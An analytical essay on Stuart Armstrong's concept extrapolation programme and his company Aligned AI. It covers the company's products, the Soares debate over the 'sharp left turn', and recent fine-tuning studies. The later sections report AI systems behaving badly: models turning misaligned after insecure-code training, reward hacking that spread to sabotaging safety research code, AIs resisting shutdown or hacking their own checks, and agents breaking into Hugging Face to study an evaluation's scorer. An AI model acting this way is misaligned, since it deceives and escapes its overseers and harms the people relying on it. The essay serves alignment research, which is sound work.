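If the concept is indeterminate, an AI that reports a single answer has made a mistake, however confident it is. Following Field's rule, the AI could instead rely on whatever holds under every acceptable reading. This approach, like a conservative combination of rewards, is vulnerable to a single absurd reading.

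If extending a concept is a decision, it matters who makes it and how. An AI could work out the candidates and their consequences, but it shouldn't present its own preference as a finding about the word or steer people towards the answer it expects. Existing experiments hardly test whether an algorithm can handle an unsettled concept. HappyFaces and CoinRun have right answers that their designers knew in advance, so a high score on them is evidence only that an algorithm can recover a settled one.

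Armstrong concludes from the lack of a settled answer that theory guarantees neither the success nor the failure of alignment. He told AXRP that if human values had a true essence, some alignment method would have to succeed in theory, even if people failed to reach it in practice. He doesn't think they have one, which removes that guarantee but also removes the argument that alignment must fail because it can't reach the ideal.

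The first half of this is too optimistic, because a true answer can exist without any method being able to find it. The second half removes only one argument for failure. Even if there is no ideal, there could still be no way to extend human values that most people would find tolerable across everything a powerful AI might do. Armstrong grants that it is easy to construct toy examples in which extrapolation fails because there are too many options and bad choices do too much harm. He believes that human values can be extended safely to such extremes, but thinks that how hard this is is far more an experimental question than a theoretical one. Where the concept is unsettled, the experimenters would have to judge the results by values that people are still working out.

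## Aligned AI: its strategy, products and record

Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman launched Aligned AI in Oxford in February 2022 to work out how AI systems can extrapolate values, and to get companies to use the results. The EA Forum's *Aligned AI* describes it as a benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a declared public purpose, in this case to reduce the existential risk from AI. Armstrong, previously a senior researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, announced the company on 17 February in *Why I’m co-founding Aligned AI*. Gorman became its chief executive and Armstrong its chief technology officer.

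Gorman and Armstrong had already worked together on research. Fortune (2023) reports that they met at a talk he gave on why an AI that knows only how people behave will misjudge what they want. In EnSpire Oxford's interview *Rebecca Gorman, co-founder of Aligned AI*, she named Armstrong and Sophia Metz, founder of the business Meltdown, among the people she was most pleased to have brought onto the team.

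### Why a company?

The founders believed that alignment research was stuck on one problem, how to extend values from one context to another, and that solving it was "necessary and almost sufficient" for alignment. They also thought few people were working on it, and that they had made enough progress on the key concepts to show it was tractable. Their commercial strategy went roughly as follows:

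1. The first general AI may need to be aligned from the start.
2. Alignment methods should therefore be in use throughout the world's algorithms before anyone builds one.
3. Companies will pay for such methods in today's more limited systems, because they want algorithms that don't misbehave in new situations and that become cautious or ask for guidance when something is ambiguous.
4. A company that already supplies these methods can upgrade them as its customers' systems become more capable.

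A charity could have done the research, but the founders also cared who would use it. Gorman recalled asking Armstrong how alignment research would get into the AIs people were building. He would answer that DeepMind, OpenAI and similar companies would build it in, and she would ask, "But what about everybody else?" She also hoped to hire talented people who might otherwise have taken well-paid jobs elsewhere so they could donate their earnings.

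The third step doesn't depend on new laws. In the company's question-and-answer session of March 2022, the founders compared their planned product to the design software that engineers use for bridges and skyscrapers. They said engineers would buy such software even without regulation because they want their bridges to stay up, and companies would likewise pay for Aligned AI's product to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity. The analogy is reasonable, but a buyer can more easily tell whether a bridge is standing than whether an AI will behave well in new conditions.

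The strategy also requires a method that works on systems much simpler than a general AI. One reader of the announcement asked what it added to coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's older proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and were smarter. Armstrong answered that Yudkowsky's proposal extrapolates a person and gets the values from that, while his own extrapolates the features and concepts in a model. An algorithm can do the latter without any information about human psychology. This matters commercially because a factory could use such an algorithm to sort objects long before anyone had a theory of human values.

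Another reader downvoted the announcement because it didn't say what new development had made Armstrong so optimistic. Armstrong replied that the problem was central to alignment, so progress on it was unlikely to be wasted, and that the team had already produced some key concepts. When someone else asked which AIs the company could align at that point and what it would charge to align a 20-billion-parameter language model, Armstrong referred him to Gorman on LinkedIn.

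In the March session, Armstrong said that a rapid increase in AI capabilities might produce a superintelligence before the company's work was ready. He also said the work might become harder if the best algorithms became less interpretable. He expected that success by most other safety groups would help.

### What the company released

One commenter on the announcement thought the company could more easily sell a wider package of "trustworthy AI services" that also dealt with bias and privacy, since businesses already wanted help with those. Another suggested partnering with a firm that offered such services. The founders welcomed these ideas, and several of their later products would fit such a package. Fewer than half of the company's best-known outputs apply concept extrapolation.

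| Output | Purpose | Does it use concept extrapolation? |
|---|---|---|
| Tank and forest classifier | Find a second rule that fits the same labels | Yes |
| HappyFaces benchmark (by 2023) | Test whether an algorithm can separate text from facial expression | It measures it |
| Prompt evaluator (2022) | Screen prompts sent to a chatbot | No |
| faAIr (by 2023) | Measure gender bias in language models | No |
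| EquitAI (by 2023) | Make language models produce text without gender bias | Not as described |
| ACE (game result in 2023, method in 2025) | Generate candidate concepts or rewards | Yes |
| AI Chaperones (2025) | Detect and prevent unhealthy attachments to chatbots | Not as described |

The image classification work came closest to the original plan. In *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation*, the company asks what an AI trained on data about adults should do when it encounters a child. A business could easily have that problem, so the example is a better advertisement for the service than images of faces with words written across them.

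Aligned AI's faAIr is a different kind of project, which tests language models for bias. Slides from the Internet Governance Forum explain it with the sentence "The doctor yelled at the nurse because she was late." The tester asks a language model who was late, then changes "she" to "he" and asks again.

| Pronoun | Probability of "the nurse" | Probability of "the doctor" |
|---|---|---|
| She | 85% | 10% |
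| He | 5% | 90% |

Changing one word raises "the doctor" from 10% to 90%. People usually yell at someone else for being late, so a model that reasoned from the situation would choose the nurse both times. faAIr measures this kind of contrast but allows for legitimate differences, such as suggesting Sue as a name for a girl and James for a boy. The slides also report more bias in fiction than in text about work.

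This test is useful but doesn't need concept extrapolation, because the tester already knows that gender shouldn't affect the answer. In HappyFaces and CoinRun, most of the work is discovering which features could matter. EquitAI, the companion product, constrains a language model so that its text is free of gender bias. It won a CogX prize in September 2023 for "Best Innovation in Mitigating Algorithm Bias".

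In 2022, the company also released an open-source tool that used a language model to check prompts before a chatbot answered them. *Defense Against the Dark Prompts* (2025) tests this approach further.

In August 2025, Aligned AI announced AI Chaperones, a framework that uses a large language model to detect and prevent parasocial relationships with chatbots. A parasocial relationship is a one-sided attachment, like the one a viewer might form with a television presenter.

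It isn't clear why the company moved in these directions. It may have been following the advice to sell what businesses already wanted while it continued its main research. It may also have found few buyers for concept extrapolation. ChatGPT came out nine months after the company's launch and probably shifted customers' attention from the faults of image classifiers to those of chatbots.

### What outsiders can check

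Aligned AI has published enough for other researchers to test some of its claims. The HappyFaces images are public, so anyone can run a new algorithm on them. Researchers can also rebuild the classifier version of ACE from the equations in the 2025 paper on selective disagreement. That paper doesn't cover the CoinRun agent, so it is less useful for repeating the CoinRun experiment.

A company that sells a method has a reason to withhold the details. So for about two years after the CoinRun result, people who wanted to know whether ACE worked had to rely mainly on Aligned AI's own account.

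That account was sometimes much stronger than the evidence. One press release, published by Silicon Canals as *Aligned AI’s breakthrough enables AI systems to “think” in human-like concepts*, presented the CoinRun result as progress towards human-like thought, although a person had chosen between the agent's two candidate goals. The release also claimed that the company's earlier work on concept extrapolation helps models behave safely while they wait for human feedback. The closest published evidence for this is the "prudent" CoinRun agent, but that experiment counted coins and didn't measure safety separately.

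No one appears to have independently replicated ACE, and no customer or other AI laboratory is publicly known to use it. Private contracts could exist, since companies don't always disclose their suppliers. But Aligned AI's strategy was to spread alignment methods throughout the algorithmic world, and adoption on that scale would be easy to notice.

Two outside papers from 2026, *CoMPASS* and *From Parasocial Scripts to Dyadic Persistence in Autonomous AI-Agent Communities*, cite the company's work on chaperones. *CoMPASS* introduces a benchmark for how much language models reinforce parasocial behaviour. The citations show that other researchers have noticed the work, but not that anyone has deployed it, and they provide no evidence about concept extrapolation.

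Armstrong predicted in 2022 that solving a tenth of the problem would bring more than a tenth of the benefit, because value extrapolation would make other safety methods easier, including interpretability and limits on an AI's impact. Even if the company has solved that much, the benefit is not yet visible in anyone else's work.

He also offered a standard for judging whether the whole problem was solved. When a reader asked how he would know, he compared the question to asking in 1968 how anyone would know they had solved the moon landing. NASA could point to related problems it had already solved, such as getting into space and separating and reconnecting the modules, and to a plan that covered the likely contingencies. Armstrong's equivalent evidence for value extrapolation included:

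- an AI that could successfully run a school, given a list of human moral principles
- good behaviour on testable parts of more complicated situations
- models of how extrapolation works in extreme situations, with strong arguments that the models are right
- determined attempts to break the method that fail
- inspections of the AI's internal workings that find what the designers expected

The company's published results are on much smaller problems than the school, and its theorem about ACE doesn't address how human values extend to extreme situations. This doesn't show that the approach is wrong, since NASA also began with small rockets. But the company's record supports its early claim to have useful concepts far better than its claim that solving the problem would be almost enough for alignment.

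### The company since 2025

The latest dated signs of activity are from November 2025, when the company launched *Demystifying Technology*, a podcast in which Gorman discussed AI companions, "chatbot psychosis" and how technology companies benefit from keeping their models mysterious. The company also commented on OpenAI's finances on Bluesky on 11 November. It is unclear whether Aligned AI was still operating in October 2026.

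Armstrong is still pursuing the idea, under the name "value generalisation". In 2026 he began looking for people and funding for a new research organisation or commercial venture that would build on his old posts and on research done at Aligned AI. This suggests that the idea is no longer being developed mainly at Aligned AI, though the company may still be open.

*Value generalisation 2* (2026) keeps much of the 2022 strategy. Armstrong again proposes to start with limited abilities that are useful in themselves. An AI that can recognise when it is about to cause a disaster in an unfamiliar situation is useful even if all it does is stop. If it can also work out which concepts matter in that situation, it can ask a person a sensible question. He still wants the method in real products, because he thinks that if it stays in academic papers, people will ignore it or use it only to make AIs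 more capable.

The concern that research on extending values will also make AIs more powerful is now much more prominent. Armstrong (2026) argues in *Value generalisation Theory of Change* that it will have this effect. To extend "happiness" to a new setting, an AI has to learn how smiles, hormones and people's reports of their feelings relate to one another, and what could make them diverge. The same ability would help it pursue any other goal in unfamiliar settings. Armstrong says he will search for a method without this side effect but isn't optimistic. He would rather do the work early, while AIs are weaker and easier to control.

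This changes the argument for a company. In 2022, the main advantage of a company was that it could bring alignment methods to everybody. In 2026, Armstrong adds that a company can more easily keep dangerous research private, or license it to a trustworthy body on conditions. The two aims can be compatible if the company sells finished products and keeps the methods behind them secret. But customers and other researchers would then have the same trouble checking its claims as they had with ACE before 2025, and the consequences of a mistake could be much worse.

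A company also has investors who expect a profit. Armstrong proposes to counter this financial pressure with staff and investors who care about AI safety, and with an independent ethics board that would own the intellectual property and could block its use. He doubts this would be enough, and says he wouldn't expect to be immune to the pressure himself. He takes OpenAI's experience to show that a board has little real power if employees are ready to leave and continue the work at a partner company.

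Armstrong's remedy is to let the board order a "pivot to immediate profit". The company would give up the dangerous research and make money from safer ideas it had developed and set aside. He thinks this might be more profitable, on average, than the long-term research, so investors would have less reason to resist the board. That depends on whether the side products sell. Aligned AI, the closest precedent, developed several, including its tools for bias and for screening prompts, but how much they earned isn't public.

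## Whether concept extrapolation addresses the hard part of alignment

*Concept extrapolation key posts*, a guide to Armstrong's writing on the subject, calls concept extrapolation necessary and almost sufficient for alignment. Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the best-known criticism of that claim in 2022. He thought Armstrong's company was doing useful but minor work that didn't address the hardest part of alignment.

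### The argument

Armstrong has made the argument in pieces since 2021, most fully in his 2026 posts on value generalisation. Put together, it goes roughly like this:

1. People state goals in terms of features of a world model, such as lives, happiness and suffering.
2. Nobody can rigorously define those features for every future a powerful AI could bring about.
3. An AI that optimises a loosely defined feature will tend to end up where the definition and the intention come apart, because high scores are often easiest to get there.
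4. Designers can't avoid this by splitting alignment into simpler problems, such as keeping an AI's impact low or making it easy to switch off, because "impact" and "off" can splinter too.
5. So nobody can align a powerful AI without solving concept extrapolation.
6. People can convey what they want in ordinary situations, using examples and a short list of principles.
7. An AI that extends concepts at least as well as people do can get from there to acceptable values in unfamiliar situations.
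8. The AI acts on the values it arrives at.
9. So solving concept extrapolation is almost enough to align a powerful AI.

Armstrong illustrates the seventh step with Frodo, the hero of *The Lord of the Rings*. Frodo understood "throw the ring into the fires of Mount Doom" without anyone telling him not to rename his house Mount Doom and use the fireplace. An AI that could extend instructions this well would need far fewer rules.

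Someone can accept that concept extrapolation is necessary and still deny that it is nearly sufficient. Franklin and colleagues argue for its necessity.

### Is it necessary?

The argument depends most on the fourth step, since other safety researchers hope to make an AI safe without first teaching it much about human values. Armstrong says he has looked for such methods for years and found only ones that work within narrow limits. For example, an AI that is indifferent to one particular off switch won't try to stop people from pressing it, but it might melt the button down to make a commemorative coin. To prevent that, the AI would have to respect the button's purpose, which again requires extending a concept.

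He has made the same point with Eliezer Yudkowsky's test, in which an AI has to put two strawberries, identical down to the cellular level, on a plate and then do nothing else. Suppose the AI works out that its activity has slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will noticeably shift the planets' orbits in a billion years. Killing every human would be a trivial side effect by comparison if we measured impact by the mass displaced. An AI can't tell which of these impacts is the large one unless it knows something about what people value.

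Rohin Shah agreed but thought this showed very little. Even GPT-3, a language model from 2020, contained a lot of knowledge about human values. A safe AI would need some of that knowledge, but not an answer to every exotic case in philosophy. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* also questions whether safety requires human-like concepts, since an AI with alien motivations might still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. Soares himself would give the first powerful AIs simple, limited goals and leave the question of what humanity values to a later process.

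In his 2026 posts, Armstrong concedes that another method might need only a limited ability to extend concepts, but he says that the method and that ability together would then fully solve value generalisation. One candidate is scalable oversight, in which weaker AIs help people supervise a stronger one, or AIs debate each other in front of a human judge. If it worked, Armstrong would say that it had brought human judgement about new cases into the system.

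This reply makes the necessity claim nearly impossible to refute. If every successful method counts as solving concept extrapolation, the claim gives researchers no reason to work on concept extrapolation directly. Armstrong recognises that the case for doing so rests on a judgement call about whether these problems are really one problem. He says the way to find out is to try the framework and see whether it succeeds or "falls apart into disparate disconnected problems".

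A weaker version of the claim is convincing. Even if a powerful AI's only job is to copy a strawberry, it has to extend a few concepts acceptably, such as "harm" and "stop". This doesn't imply that the AI has to determine whether someone without a continuous identity can be happy.

### The sharp left turn

Soares's objection matters to the argument for sufficiency. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he predicts that some team will eventually build an AI that generalises far beyond its training, well enough to master fields like physics, bioengineering and psychology. He calls this the "sharp left turn", and expects the AI's abilities to carry over to its new circumstances but its good behaviour to break down.

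His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on more copies of their genes, but they evolved hunger and a liking for sex rather than a desire to spread genes. These drives spread their genes well enough until humans became capable of abstract reasoning. People could then have adopted genetic success as their goal, but they invented condoms instead.

Soares explains the difference between capabilities and goals with what he calls an attractor well. Many kinds of training push an AI towards accurate beliefs and good planning, because these help with almost any task and share a simple logical structure. Nothing comparable pushes it towards the goals its designers had in mind. Suppose designers train an AI not to assume that bad outcomes are unlikely, and to let them switch it off. Soares expects the first lesson to last, because wishful thinking is bad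 for any plan, but he expects the second to fail because being switched off is also bad for almost any plan.

Armstrong describes a similar asymmetry. An AI that only wants to predict the world can discard a concept that stops being useful, as biologists discarded vitalism, the idea that living things contain a special life force. An AI told to prevent suffering can't discard "suffering" when its model of physics no longer includes the concept. Observation also corrects bad predictions, but it isn't enough to correct bad values. So both men expect capabilities to generalise more easily than values.

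The prediction rests heavily on one example, the rise of humans. Soares grants that human designers can foresee difficulties that natural selection couldn't, though he doubts that current proposals take advantage of this. He also says that most of the advance evidence he expects is already available, so people who doubt him now will probably continue to until it is too late, which he admits is inconvenient. This makes the prediction hard to test, but it doesn't show that the prediction is false.

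*Sharp left turn discourse*, a review of the debate, describes the danger as a series of "wrenching distribution shifts" in which an AI repeatedly changes its ontology, its ideas and the options open to it. In Armstrong's terms, each of these shifts is a splintering. He and Soares therefore worry about much the same danger, but disagree about what would get an AI through it safely.

### Aiming an AI at anything

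Soares thinks it is harder to aim a powerful AI at all than to decide where to aim it. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, he gives the example of an AI meant to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. "Diamond" is a much easier concept than "happiness", since it is just carbon atoms bonded in a particular lattice, and this AI doesn't even have to accept correction. Designers could train it to make diamond-like things in many environments, but Soares still expects it to pursue something else after the sharp left turn, and he says nobody knows how to prevent that.

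The diamond example directly challenges the claim of near-sufficiency because it leaves little for concept extrapolation to do. If the AI discovered deeper physics, it would still have to find what corresponds to a carbon atom in its new model, which is the translation problem de Blanc studied. But an AI could translate "diamond" perfectly without having any interest in making diamonds.

### The 2022 exchange

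Soares discussed many research plans in that post, mostly through invented dialogues. For Armstrong's plan, he used real quotations, including a Twitter reply from his colleague Rob Bensinger and emails from Gorman and Armstrong.

Bensinger first objected that making an image classifier cautious has little in common with making a general AI safe. He compared the two to building a safe bridge and building a safe elevator. Gorman agreed that aligning a general AI isn't just making narrow systems robust on a larger scale. But she thought researchers needed a version of the problem small enough to study immediately, and hoped that some of the methods would carry over. Armstrong added that, after many years of work, he believed high-level philosophy and mathematics had gone as far as they could for now. He expected the next theoretical insights to come from practical experiments, which he said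 had already improved his understanding of splintering.

Their reply has held up in part. The image work led Armstrong to notice that unlabelled data can be used to tell which features vary separately, and this matters well beyond images. He also said the company would move on to other kinds of system, and it later used ACE in a game-playing agent and in small language models. But Soares had asked for an example of research on cautious classifiers that would help with a sharp left turn, and the examples he got were about finding the intended feature in a fixed set of data. None of the systems the company has since tested became dramatically more capable partway through.

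Bensinger also worried that people would hear "our image classifiers are aligned" and conclude that the field was doing well. Neither Gorman nor Armstrong really answers this in the published exchange. Their company later subtitled a paper about one video game "Solving Goal Misgeneralisation", which supports his concern.

He also agreed that someone would have to solve value extrapolation eventually, but thought the bottleneck was interpretability, or understanding what happens inside an AI. Gorman answered that the company was working towards something that would serve the same purpose better than current approaches. Armstrong suggested that the image work might already offer a new form of interpretability. When a program requests a label for a smiling face marked SAD, people learn which two reward functions it is comparing, even if they don't know how it represents faces or text.

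This gives real insight into a system and takes little effort, but it is limited to the candidates the program presents and to pictures a person can make sense of. The image wouldn't reveal which reward an agent was pursuing, or that it had a third goal it never presented for labeling. Soares warns, in discussing another plan, that an AI's concepts may quickly become unreadable to tools that worked on its earlier versions. An ambiguous example drawn from such concepts might mean nothing to the person asked to label it. Bensinger therefore has the stronger case on interpretability, though the two approaches could complement each other.

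The exchange ends with Soares's own complaint. Armstrong had written that an AI should update its reward function when it moves to a different world model, so that "Capability increases should lead immediately to alignment increases (or at least alignment changes)". Soares understood from this that Armstrong wanted alignment to generalise when capabilities do, and that he hoped to get image classifiers to ask for labels on ambiguous data. Soares put the second idea on a list of shallow ideas that are worth implementing. He thought it would be an extra safeguard for an AI that designers already knew how to aim, but wouldn't help them aim it.

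Soares's summary slightly undersells the programme, because Armstrong regards asking for labels as a stopgap. His proposal to update the reward whenever the model changes goes much deeper. Soares had even said that some version of it might belong with natural abstractions, as an approach that could help with the core problem if it succeeded far better than he expected. But the emails describe what the update should achieve, not how to achieve it in an AI that is rapidly rebuilding its own concepts. Armstrong's parenthesis also matters, because a reward that changes with the world model can change for the worse.

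Armstrong warns in *Different views of alignment have different consequences for imperfect methods* that such an update could also fail if the AI has a separate component that detects changes in its environment, because the AI will have a reason to hack that component. He concludes that the updating has to be part of how the AI learns, instead of something it calls on in special situations. This requirement is sensible, but it rules out the simplest way of adding concept extrapolation to an existing system.

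### Three separate tasks

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three tasks as one. The right concept has to be among the AI's candidates, something has to select it, and the AI has to act on that concept, even after becoming more capable.

| Published work | Right concept among the candidates | Selecting it | Acting on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HappyFaces and the ACE classifiers | Yes, for two known features | Not tested: researchers used the right answers to match classifiers to features | No |
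| ACE on faked measurements | Yes | Yes, using the fact that agents fake only good results | No |
| CoinRun, ACE agent | Yes | A person chose between two images | Yes, after further training |
| CoinRun, prudent agent | Yes | Not needed: it averaged the candidates | Yes, after further training |

CoinRun is the only one of these experiments that involves the last task, and it shows why the task is separate. The original agent's reward was already correct, but that didn't make the agent pursue the coin. The ACE agent did better because its designers trained it on the new reward. They could do that because they had full control of the agent and training still determined its behaviour.

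Soares doubts that designers will be in this position after a sharp left turn. Much of what humans can do comes from culture and textbooks rather than genes, and he similarly expects an AI to make many of its gains outside training. Designers might then have the right reward function but no reliable way to get the AI to adopt it. If he is wrong, and an AI's abilities and goals keep coming from training that people control, choosing the right reward solves much more of the problem.

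### How language models extend what they learn

Since 2025, experiments on language models have provided better evidence about the last two tasks. Most of these experiments use fine-tuning, or training an existing model a little further on a narrow set of examples.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered requests for code with insecure code and didn't warn the user. They then asked the model eight questions they had selected on other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Some of these answers praised the idea of AI enslaving humans. The rate was lower on a broader set of questions.

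The training examples fit at least two descriptions, "write insecure code" and "act against the user's interests". In another version, the users asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. The code was the same, but the second description no longer fit, and the fine-tuned model didn't become broadly misaligned.

This strongly supports Armstrong's diagnosis. The examples had more than one natural extension, and the model partly learned the worse one with no sign that another was possible. It also gives Soares some support, because a few thousand examples about code undid part of the model's earlier safety training.

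*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley, Cocola and colleagues, 2025) has a stranger example. After the researchers fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for birds, it answered questions about other topics as if it were living in the nineteenth century, for instance citing the electric telegraph as a major recent invention. "Use the old names" and "it is the nineteenth century" both fit a list of old bird names, and few designers would have thought to rule out the second.

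Other researchers have found ways to control which extension a model learns. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on answers that were always in Spanish and in capital letters, so the two features matched perfectly, as text and expression do in HappyFaces. Adding one sentence, "You always speak in Spanish", to the prompt during training and removing it afterwards was enough to separate them. The model learned to write in capitals but answered in English. This is plausibly because the instruction already made Spanish answers more likely, so training put less pressure on the model to use Spanish by default.

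Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) instead developed concept ablation fine-tuning, which looks for directions in the model's internal activity that correspond to concepts. People decide which of these concepts the model shouldn't rely on, and the method blocks them during fine-tuning. When a model was fine-tuned on the insecure code, the method made misaligned answers about ten times rarer without changing the training examples or reducing performance on the training task.

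Both methods go further than the published work on concept extrapolation in that they change which concept governs the behaviour of a fairly capable, general model. This supports the view that designers can select a concept and make a system act on it, at least at this level of ability. But neither method finds the alternatives without human help. The designer has to describe the unwanted habit beforehand or recognise the unwanted concept when it appears, so an algorithm that proposed good candidates would be valuable. The second method also supports Bensinger's view of the bottleneck, since it depends on looking inside the model.

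An experiment at Anthropic is the most worrying for anyone who relies on ordinary training. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in real coding environments where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat and also became misaligned in ways nobody had rewarded. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Standard safety training with chat-style prompts made the model behave well in chats, but it stayed misaligned when it worked as an agent.

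That gap between chats and agent work resembles Soares's prediction that good behaviour can seem reliable in one setting and fail in another. However, when the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but the broader misalignment fell by 75–90%. The model generalised differently from cheating when it was presented as acceptable, which fits Armstrong's account better than the idea that goals simply drift.

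Good behaviour can also spread. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI report that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore a misaligned model's good behaviour. If goals were as detached from everything else as Soares's picture suggests, such a small correction would be unlikely to have such a broad effect.

None of these models went through a sharp left turn during the experiments. *Sharp left turn discourse* argues that observing models before such a change can't settle whether alignment would survive it. Soares said in 2022 that language models' good answers to moral questions were little evidence against his view, because he expected them too. By the same standard, failures in today's models do little to support his view.

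### Knowing a concept and acting on it

When a model is trained on an enormous amount of human writing, that writing probably covers most of the concepts people would put into a goal and many of the hard cases. A reader of Armstrong's 2026 posts argued that such models imitate human psychology, so their values should extend about as far as people's do and become uncertain where people would. If so, the model already has the right candidates, and generating them is no longer the main difficulty.

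Armstrong disagrees, and *Value generalisation 2* includes a small test. Plato is supposed to have defined man as a featherless biped, and Diogenes responded by holding up a plucked chicken. Armstrong gave Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 a disguised version of the story, in which a listener grabs "one of his fellows" by the neck and argues that the fellow isn't really human, since he is small, pale and a bit stupid. Claude recognised the similarity to the old story and even recommended using a plucked bird, but it never considered that the fellow might be a plucked bird. Armstrong concludes that language models are good at discussing concepts once someone has chosen the relevant ones, but poor at noticing when the description itself omits something.

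This is weak evidence because it comes from one prompt, and many human readers would have made the same mistake, since "fellow" usually means a person. A commenter also pointed out that Diogenes's audience could see the chicken, while Claude had only a few words of text.

The same commenter raised a more serious problem, that recent models seem to pursue success at the task in the narrowest sense. One example was from July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. The commenter thought the agents were trying to get the answers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in August that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. On either account, the agents could probably have explained why people would object to a break-in. Better candidate concepts wouldn't have helped much if the agents weren't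 acting on the ones they had.

Armstrong agrees with Soares on this point. He wrote in August 2026 that an AI's ability to work out what people would consider best is of no use unless designers can build it into the AI's goals. He therefore wants value generalisation to be an explicit mechanism that designers can identify and connect to the goals from the start. When the commenter asked how anyone could verify that such an AI's actions met its moral goals, he answered, "By construction and by design." Researchers would develop an algorithm for extending values, test it and partly prove that it does so at least as well as a human would, and then use its output as the AI's goal. He added that a literature already exists on giving reinforcement-learning agents uncertain goals.

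That would work for an agent that stores its goal in a separate, readable place and scores every plan against it. Language models don't store goals this way. Their goals, so far as they have any, come from training, and the insecure-code experiment shows that these can differ greatly from what the examples seemed to teach. Armstrong could answer that this is a reason to build AIs differently, and he does want new designs. But then "almost sufficient" assumes a new kind of AI as well as a new way of extending concepts, and the published work on concept extrapolation doesn't yet include such an AI.
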